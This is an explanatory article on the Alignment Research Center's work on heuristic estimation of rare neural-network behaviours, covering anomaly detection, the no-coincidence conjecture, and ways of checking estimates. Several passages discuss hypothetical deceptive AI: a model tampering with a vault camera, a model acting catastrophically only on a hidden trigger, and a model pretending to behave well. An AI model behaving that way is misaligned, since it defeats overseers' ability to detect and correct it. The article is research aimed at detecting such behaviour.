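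The estimate could then guide training, as the cumulant estimates did in the distillation experiment. Training on the estimate could make a disaster less likely before it has ever occurred, whereas ordinary training may never respond to a disaster that doesn't come up in its samples. Importance sampling can also help with training, but only by finding inputs that cause the event and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. ARC's 2024 post *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents methods that don't rely on such inputs. Nobody has yet shown that training on an estimate removes a rare behaviour from a language model. A low estimate doesn't guarantee safety, and Parulekar and Liu warn against treating theirs as a certified bound.

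ARC also hopes to use heuristic arguments to detect when a model produces an output for an unusual reason, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose a model guards a diamond in a vault and predicts that a camera will keep showing it. The prediction is normally right because the diamond stays in the vault, but the model might make the same prediction because a thief is about to put a photograph in front of the camera. Checking the prediction against the camera won't reveal the theft, since the camera shows a diamond either way. ARC would look for a heuristic argument that explains the model's predictions on a large set of trusted inputs, then check whether the same argument explains its prediction on each new input. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a different reason. Every new input differs in some way from the earlier ones, so an explanation that is too narrow causes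 many false alarms, while one that is too broad may also fit the prediction made because of the photograph, and the theft would be missed.

### Who chooses the distribution?

The most serious objection to using probability estimates for safety is that they depend on a distribution of inputs, which someone has to specify formally. If that distribution leaves out the inputs that trigger the harmful behaviour, the correct answer is zero, and even a perfect estimator gives false reassurance.

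Members of Hilton's audience raised it in two forms. One asked why the probability under an ordinary distribution should be a good guide to what happens under an adversarial one. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same problem, because someone has to come up with plausible situations, but he wasn't sure this was a good answer. Another asked how anyone would think of a distribution that contains the trigger, and compared the problem to predicting in advance that humans would like ice cream. Hilton answered with the example with randomised details, where the tester has to know roughly which details matter but not the right value for each.

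A distribution can also be defined implicitly, for example over all inputs that SHA-256 hashes to a long string of zeros. Nobody can produce such an input, so sampling is impossible, but Hilton suggests that an estimator might be able to use the description directly.

Real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, come as examples, with no formula for their distribution. The activation methods of 2024 can handle this because they need only a supply of random inputs. The cumulant algorithm needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and Wu and colleagues describe extending it to distributions known only through examples as a key challenge. A second model that generates text could serve as the formal distribution, but an estimator would then have to analyse both models.

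The harmful event also needs a formal definition. Outputting one particular token is easy to define, but ARC concedes that it is unrealistic, because a simple filter could block the token. For a more realistic event, such as writing faulty code, ARC suggests asking another language model whether the code contains a bug and using the answer as the definition. A commenter in the forum discussion *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks* objects that training against the estimate could then exploit mistakes in this second model as well as in the estimator. The commenter also expects a large gap between estimating what a network does in one pass and estimating what it does over a long chain of reasoning, where each token it chooses becomes part of its next input. The language-model benchmark of 2024 and 2026 covers only a single pass.

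## Whether a good argument always exists

If a quantity has a surprising value that no short argument explains, even an ideal G will estimate it badly, because G only combines the arguments it receives. ARC's programme therefore depends on the mathematical claim that anything sufficiently surprising has an explanation short enough to use.

### Gowers's principle

Mathematicians believe that π is a normal number, which roughly means that every digit appears equally often in its decimal expansion, but nobody has proved it. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives Gowers's explanation for this belief. There is no apparent reason for π to favour some digits, especially not one that would leave the first million digits looking evenly distributed. Without a reason, an uneven expansion would be an outrageous coincidence. Gowers's no-coincidence principle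 is that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, then there is a reason for it.

Suppose 11 per cent of the first million digits of π were 3s. If the digits behaved like random draws, we would expect 100,000 of them to be 3s, with a standard deviation of 300, so 110,000 would be about 33 standard deviations too many. According to the principle, someone could eventually explain the excess, though perhaps not prove that it had to happen.

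Chebyshev's bias is a real example. Below a given limit, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave remainder 1 (13 to 11 below 100). Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but their proofs assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is itself unproved.

Gowers's principle differs from ordinary induction. Someone reasoning by induction who saw too many 3s in the first million digits would expect too many in the next million. The principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which might or might not apply to later digits. If the excess continued forever for no reason, the inductive prediction would be correct but the principle would be false.

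In 2022 Christiano and colleagues conjectured that every true mathematical sentence has a deductive argument for its plausibility. Such an argument can be much weaker than a proof. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, might have no proof. But the presumption of independence suggests that one million is the sum of two primes in roughly 2,600 ways and that larger even numbers usually have more, so an exception among large numbers would be very surprising. A counterexample to the 2022 conjecture would be a true sentence that still looked extremely unlikely after every relevant argument had been considered.

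### A version about circuits

Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute. In 2023 ARC formulated a precise version about reversible circuits, in which different inputs to a gate always give different outputs. A random circuit has n² layers of n gates each. Every gate turns three bits into three bits, and is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 reversible gates of that size. Each layer assigns the circuit's 3n wires to its gates at random.

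Such a circuit C turns 3n bits into 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

Researchers conjecture that deep random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles of all possible inputs. If so, property P is very rare. With n = 20, about a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros, and each has about a one-in-a-million chance (2⁻²⁰) of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros. We should therefore expect about a million such inputs. The chance that there are none, as property P requires, is roughly e^(−2²⁰), or one in 2^1,500,000. There are fewer than 2^232,000 circuits of this size, so we shouldn't expect even one to have property P by luck.

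Some circuits do have it. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure like this, which a short message can point out. Formally, there is a checker V, an algorithm that takes a circuit C and an advice string π and runs in polynomial time, such that:

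1. For every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1, meaning that V accepts.
2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

V can accept a circuit that lacks property P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and has no visible structure in the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ different cases then matter, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving n final zeros, so the circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have property P by chance, and the only structure anyone can point out to it is that the first n bits stay the same. It will therefore accept others that lack property P.

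ARC first tried simpler versions of the conjecture, including one about circuits that output 1 on every input. But many natural kinds of deep random circuit almost always give a constant output, so a constant output is no coincidence. A checker could also ignore the advice and test a few inputs. The choice of gates matters too. A commenter in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* points out that a circuit built only from Toffoli gates, a standard reversible gate, always maps an all-zero input to an all-zero output. No such circuit therefore has property P, and a checker that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture.

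### Why this is weaker than having a proof

A single input is enough to show that a circuit lacks property P, but showing that it has the property means ruling out 2²ⁿ inputs, and there may be no short way to do that. The claim that statements of this kind always have short, quickly checkable proofs is equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists think is false.

The conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P. Given any ordinary circuit D with n input bits, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit blocks, x, y and z, and flips all of z if D(x) = 0 but changes nothing if D(x) = 1. This circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. (The post gives the opposite condition, apparently by mistake.) If V were never wrong, it would therefore accept a short proof for every circuit that never outputs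 1, and proving that a circuit never outputs 1 is as hard as any problem in coNP.

Allowing mistakes on a few circuits makes V's task much easier, because 99 per cent of random circuits look random. For instance, V could count the gates of each type and accept any circuit with unusual proportions as possibly structured. Neyman suspects that the conjecture still holds if V may accept only an exponentially small share of random circuits, instead of 1 per cent.

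Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every polynomial-time checker fails, which is at least as hard as proving that NP and coNP differ. If the two classes were equal, some checker would accept exactly the circuits with property P, and it would satisfy the conjecture because hardly any random circuits have that property.

Exhibiting a family of circuits and proving that they all have property P also wouldn't refute the conjecture because, as another commenter noticed, the proof could then serve as the advice. A refutation would have to show indirectly that every checker misses some circuit, without proving property P for a particular family. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms either, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance.

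The evidence is therefore informal. ARC drew small circuits at random from those with property P, and reports that each had an obvious structure that explained why it had the property. This may not hold for large circuits. ARC also found that a similar statement about graphs is true. Suppose a graph has three groups of n points, and points in different groups are joined at random with probability about 1/√n. With 10,000 points in each group, the graph should have about a million triangles, give or take a couple of thousand. Any graph with far more than ten million triangles has a structure that a fast checker can detect with the help of short advice. ARC regards this result as relatively uninteresting, because graphs allow too few kinds of structure. Neyman says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture about circuits is false.

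### Networks in place of circuits

Random neural networks often behave differently from random functions. ReLU outputs are never negative, so two unrelated inputs to a wide ReLU network produce similar activations after just one layer. The cosine of the angle between the activations is 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. A deep enough network gives nearly the same output for every input, so it is no coincidence if some kind of output never occurs.

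*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, 2025) shows when this problem disappears. Wide random networks with natural settings have nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal input. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU meets it only after we subtract its average, about 0.4. With that change, unrelated inputs stay unrelated, and a similarity of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer and keeps falling.

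Dunbar and Aaronson propose using these networks in place of random reversible circuits. Given suitable advice, a checker must still accept every network with some property that nearly independent outputs would almost never have. It must also still reject nearly all random networks. This change brings the conjecture closer to the objects ARC wants to explain, but the baseline is still a network with random weights.

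One commenter on Neyman's post wanted a version about trained networks and suggested replacing property P with "this language model predicts text well". This seems to have the same weakness as ARC's first attempt, because a checker could ignore the advice and measure the model's average error on a sample of text.

### Facts that may be true for no reason

Some readers reject the idea that a good argument always exists. One argued in the discussion that most true statements in mathematics are arbitrary and have no shorter explanation than "we checked it and it's true". For example, if someone writes a complicated program at random and it stops after exactly 100 steps, there is probably nothing to explain. On this view, mathematicians believe that true statements have reasons because they mostly study the small, tidy part of mathematics where such reasons exist.

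Hilton replied that the principle isn't meant to cover cases like that. Ten bits can specify one of about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, without any special reason. A coincidence is outrageous only when its probability is far less than one divided by the number of alternatives. ARC chose property P to meet this standard, as the figures for n = 20 show. Surprise accounting, ARC's method of scoring explanations in bits, uses the same comparison.

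The reply deals with the program that stops after 100 steps, but it makes the principle harder to test on famous conjectures, because it is unclear how many alternatives a mathematician passed over before stating each one. The principle is easier to test on circuits because we can count those of a given size.

The Hadamard conjecture is a more awkward case. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, writes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but that he and his colleagues couldn't find any simple argument for it.

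A naive count even suggests that the conjecture is false. A 100 × 100 grid has 4,950 pairs of rows, and two random rows agree in exactly half of their positions about 8 per cent of the time. If we presume that the pairs are independent, apart from a simple correction for odd and even numbers, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of this size is about 2⁻³²⁰⁰. Yet mathematicians can construct one using the arithmetic of finite fields. The construction explains why one exists at size 100, but nobody has an explanation that covers every multiple of 4. Matolcsi concludes that ARC is committed to believing either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple explanation. He calls this "an awkward thing" for an alignment agenda to rest on.

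### The matching sampling principle

ARC now tests its methods against the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that mechanistic estimates can be at least as accurate as sampling when both use the same amount of computation. This comparison makes partial success easier to measure.

The exact statement in ARC's 2025 post starts with an architecture M, such as a neural network of a certain shape, and its parameters θ. The architecture takes two strings of bits, c and x, and returns a number M_θ(c, x). For a given c, the quantity to estimate is the average of this number over random x. The principle is that every architecture M has an estimator G_M such that, for every θ, there is an advice string π, at most a constant times as long as θ, with the following properties for every tolerance ε > 0:

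1. The time G_M takes is at most a constant times the time needed to run M_θ on 1/ε² inputs.
2. On average over random c, its squared error is no larger than that of sampling with 1/ε² inputs:

   E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

3. G_M is mechanistic, in ARC's informal sense.

An opponent may choose θ to be as difficult as possible, but the advice can then depend on θ. The advice can't depend on c, which is random. Without c, the advice could just state the answer. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, far too many to write down, so useful advice has to describe something they have in common.

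ARC doesn't require the estimator to be accurate on every c. Some architectures run c as a program, so the estimator would have to be accurate on even the hardest possible program, without any advice about it.

In the cases ARC has already handled, such as random networks, the weights belong to c and θ is empty. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues therefore takes no advice, so its success is not evidence that good advice exists for networks that need it.

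The goal is only to match sampling because G cannot always do much better, even with good advice. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but its output depends only on the first 10, and purely by chance it outputs 1 on 502 of their 1,024 combinations, or 49 per cent. Given the advice that only those 10 bits matter, G would use its time to check the combinations. With time for all 1,024, it gets the exact answer. With time for 512, it guesses that half of the rest give 1, and its mean squared error is about a quarter of that of sampling. ARC expects much larger gains when the computation has a lot of structure, as trained networks do.

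One possible architecture is a general-purpose computer that runs θ as a program and stops it after a million steps. An estimator that worked for this architecture would work for every other, since any network can be written as such a program. In a version that ARC calls "arguably bold", the program is instead part of c, and so chosen at random, and the estimator gets no advice. It would still have to approach the right answer for every program as its time budget grew, so it would probably have to search for structure by itself.

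### Where the advice would come from

Even good advice is of little use unless someone can find it. In an earlier post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered the search for explanations the natural candidate for its main technical risk, because it had no simple reason to expect the search to be feasible.

Training makes advice necessary. It adjusts billions of weights together until the network performs well, so the weights depend on one another in ways that random weights don't. An estimator that treats the weights as random will miss those dependencies, and it may not have time to find them.

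ARC's main proposal is to build the advice during training. Suppose a training algorithm T starts from a string of random bits s, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and produces the parameters θ = T(s). In the "train and explain" version of the principle, for every such T there is an algorithm E that takes the same s, runs for at most a constant times as long, and produces the advice π = E(s). The error is now an average over s as well as c. ARC imagines E following each step of training and adding to the advice as structure appears in the weights. If E took exactly as long as T, the total computation for training would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

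The other proposal is to use a compressed version of the weights θ as the advice π. θ is efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can reconstruct it in time proportional to its length. The first step is to find an estimator that works without advice on anything that is not efficiently compressible. For any other θ, the second step is to take its most compressed form as π, check that π reconstructs θ, and apply the estimator to π.

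The idea is that structure allows compression. If the second half of a list of weights repeats the first, an estimator that treats the halves as unrelated will go wrong, but the repetition also allows a shorter description of the list. Once all such patterns have been compressed out, what remains should look random, and methods for random instances might work on it. ARC doesn't know whether it can find the compressed form as quickly as training finds the weights. The first step is also unsolved for general-purpose computers and for networks that reuse the same weights at every step.

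Suppose T tries a huge number of random settings and keeps the one whose average output is most unusual. No structure explains that average. E has access to how T made the choice and can report it in the advice, but G cannot verify the report. ARC accepts this because the guarantee already covers E's advice. Requiring verifiable advice would multiply the estimator's running time by the length of θ, which is a trillion for a network with a trillion parameters.

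### Structure that someone has hidden

Cryptographic scrambling suggests another way for explanations to fail, because it can hide a simple reason for a circuit's surprising property.

One might do this with property P by starting with two complicated reversible circuits, A and B, that both turn inputs ending in n zeros into outputs ending in n zeros. Because they are reversible, no other input produces an output ending in n zeros. The combined circuit runs A, flips every bit, and then runs B. It has property P because the flip turns the final zeros into ones, and B can't turn them all back. One would then repeatedly replace small groups of gates with equivalent groups until the three stages are no longer recognisable.

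The result may look random to everyone else, but it doesn't refute the no-coincidence conjecture, which only requires that good advice exists. The advice can list the replacements in reverse order, so the checker can undo them and recover A, the flip and B. If the scrambling took a feasible number of steps, the list has a feasible length. In general, structure that someone deliberately put into a circuit comes with a record of how they did it.

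That reply doesn't help someone who receives only the finished circuit, because finding the advice could then be as hard as breaking a code. This is a good reason to prefer the "train and explain" version, in which E tracks the weights from the start and would detect any scrambling as it happened. But it also means the method may not work for a network that has already been trained. Matolcsi raises this as a practical problem, since a company might keep adapting a model it first trained years earlier, and ARC might have to ask it to start again.

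Hidden information can also lie in the inputs. ARC gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Advice about the model might reveal that it checks for those factors, even though nobody could produce such an input.

### Two layers, one of them trained

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network covered a narrow case, a network with one very wide hidden layer and a random first set of weights. Training adjusts only the second set, which combines the hidden neurons into one number. A final activation function turns that number into the output. The estimator has to match sampling for any choice of the second set of weights.

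Cumulant propagation doesn't work here because it drops the higher-order cumulants, and an unfavourable choice of second-layer weights can make these larger than the lower-order ones.

ARC instead writes the combined number, before the final activation, as a polynomial in the inputs. The coefficients of each degree form a table, and these tables are the advice. The cumulants of the polynomial are infinite sums over the ways of multiplying the tables together. With 100 inputs, the table for degree 3 has a million entries, so the advice is short enough only if the hidden layer has about a million neurons. ARC believes it can learn the tables while training adjusts the weights.

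In 2025, ARC was still working on the infinite sums. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the number of inputs, there is enough time to approximate them by brute force. For hidden layers that are large but not enormous, the estimator has to identify and skip negligible terms, and ARC reported only partial progress on this. It also warned that the resulting algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

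### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi's posts, written with ARC's support, are the most detailed criticism of these plans. He finds it somewhat plausible that surprising facts in pure mathematics have short explanations, but he isn't convinced that the principle holds even for some proved results, such as Jacobi's theorem on the number of ways to write a number as a sum of four squares. He worries most about what happens when a network learns from the real world.

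When someone types "Barack", the language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama". The full explanation involves an election and the history behind it, none of which is inside the network. The network has only learned that one name usually follows the other in its training data. Matolcsi calls facts like this empirical regularities, and accepts that an explanation of the network has to take some of them for granted.

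An explanation can take some regularities as given, such as "Obama" following "Barack", but it has to account for others. For example, a tester might observe that a model always behaves well when asked to. If the explanation treats that as one more regularity in the data, it can't be used to tell whether the model is only pretending. Matolcsi knows of no principled way to decide which regularities need explaining.

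Explaining too much is also a problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. An explanation that derives both from gravity is better by most standards. A search that favors such explanations could use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which is not part of the model, and never reach the part of the network that matters for safety. ARC's answer at the time was that an explanation should contain no more than the model has learned. Matolcsi never understood how to turn this into a definition, or whether it makes sense for a small network that picks out the second-largest number in a list.

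Much of a model's success also depends on things outside it, such as a search engine or the people it talks to. We often explain such things by their goals. For example, a shop has food because competent people have the job of stocking it. In ARC's vault example, though, saying that the model is competent and has the goal of making the camera show a diamond would explain tampering with the camera as well as guarding the diamond.

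He estimates the chance that the full plan will work at about 0 per cent, and says his colleagues usually put it at 10 to 20 per cent. Many of his objections are that the task is extremely ambitious and that ARC has done very little of it so far, which doesn't show that the task is impossible. His objection about empirical regularities is more specific. An ARC researcher replied that he or she had at first hoped to postpone this question, but agreed that no realistic application to alignment can avoid it, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

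### Predicting the loss of a queen

Another researcher, who had returned to ARC, answered again in 2026 and described the organisation's new positions as "much bolder". In 2025 ARC was willing to treat even some logical facts as unexplained regularities, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. The researcher wrote that this was alarming because one could then treat "the model tells the truth" as an unexplained regularity too.

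ARC now intends to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. Chess between two programs is such a system, because the rules and the programs determine every result. Suppose one program is 96.2 per cent less likely to beat the other after losing its queen. ARC holds that an estimator with good advice should be able to deduce this figure from the rules and the two programs, more accurately than someone could by playing many games. Playing 10,000 games measures a winning chance to within about half a percentage point. The estimator would have to do better without accepting any piece of chess wisdom as an unexplained fact.

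The reply also removes the need to decide what deserves an explanation. The estimator, now written G_m(Y | π), has a computing budget m. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π of roughly that length that describes the structure training created and helps with any typical question about the network. π leaves out unstructured details, like the 502 combinations out of 1,024, which the estimator computes if m is large enough.

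ARC would still rely on empirical regularities for facts about the data. It would learn these as models do, by training something to predict the data, and would prefer simple facts. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of a model, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would not accept it as a basic fact. Matolcsi objected to an earlier form of this answer. He isn't surprised that a preference for simplicity produces capable models, but he doesn't see why it would lead a search to uncover a model's scheming when the scheming does nothing to explain the model's performance.

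The new position is easier to refute than the old one because, as the researcher acknowledged, ARC can no longer blame the messiness of the real world if it can't explain a network that plays chess or sorts lists. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to judge it. In 2025 he had said he would change his mind about the programme's prospects if one method could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. ARC has not yet published such a result.

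## How an estimate can be checked

People use a heuristic estimator when they can't find the true value, so they usually have nothing to compare its estimate with. Even if they later learn the true value, one good estimate may be luck. For example, a program that always returns 78 would be exactly right about the sum of the twenty square-root digits.

We can check a single estimate by looking for a proof that excludes it or an argument that changes it. To check an estimator, we need many problems with known answers. Its record on those problems is evidence of how well it does on unsolvable ones only if the two groups are alike, which someone has to judge.

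### A test set of accepted arguments

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues proposed testing an estimator on heuristic arguments that mathematicians already find convincing. Each test case consists of a quantity Y, an informal argument about it, and the value μ that the argument supports. For example, Y could be the number of twin prime pairs below 2²⁵⁶. The usual argument, with its correction factors, gives about 4.9 × 10⁷². The estimator passes if someone can translate the informal argument into a formal one, π, such that

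G(Y | Π) ≈ μ for every set of arguments Π that contains π.

The translation may be laborious, but it should be straightforward. Otherwise the translator might be supplying ideas that the informal argument lacks.

The test is hard because the estimate must stay near μ for every set, even if an adversary chooses all the arguments other than π. An estimator that adopted any number it was given would reach μ as soon as π gave that value, but it would move again when another argument gave a different one. The test is fair only if no sound argument is likely to change the estimate much. Twin primes are a good case because a large revision would be a major surprise in number theory, so any argument that causes one is probably spurious.

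An estimator fails if even one misleading argument works on it. Because nobody can try every set of arguments, an estimator that survives a thousand attempts might still fail the next one.

The test measures agreement with what mathematicians currently believe, so the accepted value could also be wrong. Before anyone knew the identity for a³ + b³ = c³, a test set might have included the conclusion that this equation almost surely has a solution. An estimator that was given the identity and correctly dropped that conclusion would have failed the test.

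The easiest way to cheat is to write the expected answers into the estimator, which works for any finite list of cases. Christiano and colleagues therefore planned to keep a large private test set that the designer hasn't seen. They also suggest looking for a simple estimator, since a short program has no room for a long list of answers. But a private test set doesn't expose every shortcut. If the set resembled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, a designer could build in Cramér's random model of the primes and pass perhaps 30 per cent of the cases without having a general rule.

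### Error for a given amount of computation

When a problem is small enough, researchers can find the true value by brute force, or get very close with an enormous sample, as Wu and colleagues did for random networks. They can then compare an estimator's mean squared error with that of sampling with the same amount of computation, without having to judge whether an argument is convincing. But an estimator that does well on these problems may do badly on larger ones, where this test can't be run.

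The result of a test also depends on which problems the testers choose. ARC and AIcrowd openly changed the shape of the random networks in their contest to help cumulant methods, but a researcher who made such a change without disclosing it could make either approach look better.

Entrants can also get a low error by fitting a formula to examples. Hilton gives this as a reason the contest doesn't use trained networks. With a fixed distribution of trained networks, people could spend a lot of computation beforehand learning to predict the average output from the weights, which would make it much harder for mechanistic methods to win. Using random networks doesn't entirely prevent this. According to Hilton, the best entries in the warm-up round seem to have fed estimates from the third-order cumulant algorithm into learned networks. This combination might not work on networks unlike those it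 was trained on.

Another way to cheat is to hide some of the computation. When the contest opened, ARC warned that its program for counting operations was "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts it holds in memory. In Phase 1, entrants could do calculations outside the counter, which were counted according to how long they took. AIcrowd banned this in Phase 2, along with compiled code, parallel threads and any calculation performed while a counted operation is running. Each program gets 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping. Entrants may still supply lookup tables and other data files, so work done before submission is not counted.

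ARC doesn't treat low error as sufficient evidence of understanding. It awards a separate prize, worth $20,000 in Phase 2, to the method it thinks most improves understanding of the problem. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, fine-tuned constants or opaque code optimised by language models.

### Proved bounds

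A proof that Y lies between two bounds shows that any estimate outside them is wrong, even if nobody knows Y. This check is useful only if the bounds are tight and someone can find the proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how tight the bounds can be, and how feasible it is to find the proofs, for small trained transformers.

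Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting weights, and the networks' accuracy averaged 99.92 per cent. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. The researchers looked for shorter proofs that the accuracy is at least some figure.

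They first worked out how the networks do the task. A transformer's attention step gives each input a weight and combines the inputs in proportion to their weights. In these networks, increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

This lets a proof skip most of the inputs. Only inputs with at most three different numbers need checking: the largest, the one in the last position, and one other. If an input mixes more numbers than that, the network is right on it as long as it is right on every simpler input that keeps the same largest and last numbers and uses at most one of the others. Proofs can be made even shorter by checking fewer cases and assuming the worst about whatever isn't calculated.

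| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| A shorter proof that uses more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same proof without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick shows how much the details matter. Suppose a network's margin of safety is the sum of two parts. The first is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. The second is about 0 when y = 0 and about 10 when y = 1, with small variations due to another variable. The sum is always about 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately guarantees only about 0, because it uses y = 1 for the first part and y = 0 for the second. The averaging trick adds the second part's average for each y to the first part before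 taking the minimum, so only the small variations need a separate worst case.

Across the 102 proof strategies tested, shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter when the simplified description matched the network more closely. Even in the strategy where this relationship was clearest, it accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation.

The bounds loosen because they must allow for the worst case, in which small errors add up. The researchers simplified each of four matrices separately and assumed that the four errors combined as badly as possible. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

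ARC funded the project, and its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (June 2024) presents the loosening bounds as a reason to prefer estimates to proofs for large networks. Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic estimator for the same kind of network. The estimator roughly follows the 34-million-operation proof but approximates the leftover errors instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

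A guarantee of at least 95.3 per cent would rule out an estimate of 90 per cent but not one of 96 or 99.9. An estimator can also pass this check without any insight. The midpoint rule would return 97.7 per cent here, halfway between the guarantee and 100, and no valid proof it has received can contradict that estimate.

The bounds are hard to fake because anyone can check the proof. But a researcher can pick a property that is easy to prove, or report a tight bound without mentioning that the proof amounts to running every input. Researchers therefore have to report the proof's length along with the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* does this by using compact proofs to grade explanations on both accuracy and simplicity.

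### Surprise accounting

An estimate can be right although the reasoning behind it is poor. To measure how much of a result an explanation accounts for, ARC uses surprise accounting. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so one fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise and ten heads in a row have 10. The total for an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

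The first term counts how often the explanation depends on something that just happened to work out. The second measures how unlikely the result still is once we accept the explanation. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but both terms are measured in bits, so we can add them.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs. The top and bottom halves each use all eight, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit is built from AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the connections. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

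With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the result has 256 bits of surprise. The explanation starts with the final gate, an OR, which takes 1 bit to specify because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

Next, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern. At the eight inputs, a connection has a NOT gate in one half exactly when the matching connection in the other half doesn't. At the seven later pairs of connections, either both connections have a NOT gate or neither does. Noticing this pattern takes 15 bits and implies that matching values in the two halves tend to be opposites. Their correlation is −1 at the inputs and shrinks by half with each layer of gates, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. That gate should therefore output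 TRUE with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125, or about 78 per cent.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds another 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. Together, the patterns mean that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

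| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total by itself, but the final step depends on it.

ARC knows that there is almost certainly no better explanation than the 23-bit one, because it built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and making the bottom half its opposite. This fixed 23 two-way choices, which would all come out right by chance about once in 8.4 million tries. More generally, if the total surprise equals the amount of selection that went into producing the result, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The amount of selection in a trained network is harder to measure, though it can't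 exceed the number of bits in the weights.

Surprise accounting still requires the missing true value. To calculate the 106.25 bits, we have to know that the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 inputs. The calculation also presumes that those outputs are independent of one another.

A list of all the outputs isn't a good explanation, since it takes 256 bits to write down and saves 256. Undercounting is an easier way to cheat. Someone who tries a thousand equally plausible patterns and reports the only one that fits should add about 10 bits for the search, because otherwise a coincidence can look like an explanation.

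### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks, as test cases. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and belong to four families, each trained on a different simple task. ARC has spent the longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and use the same weights at every step to update a set of hidden neurons.

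ARC tries to deduce each network's accuracy from its weights. It scores the estimate by its error for a given amount of computation, and uses surprise accounting to decide whether the network is fully understood.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Estimate compared with sampling | Fully understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much more efficient | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly equal | More or less |
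| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate | No |

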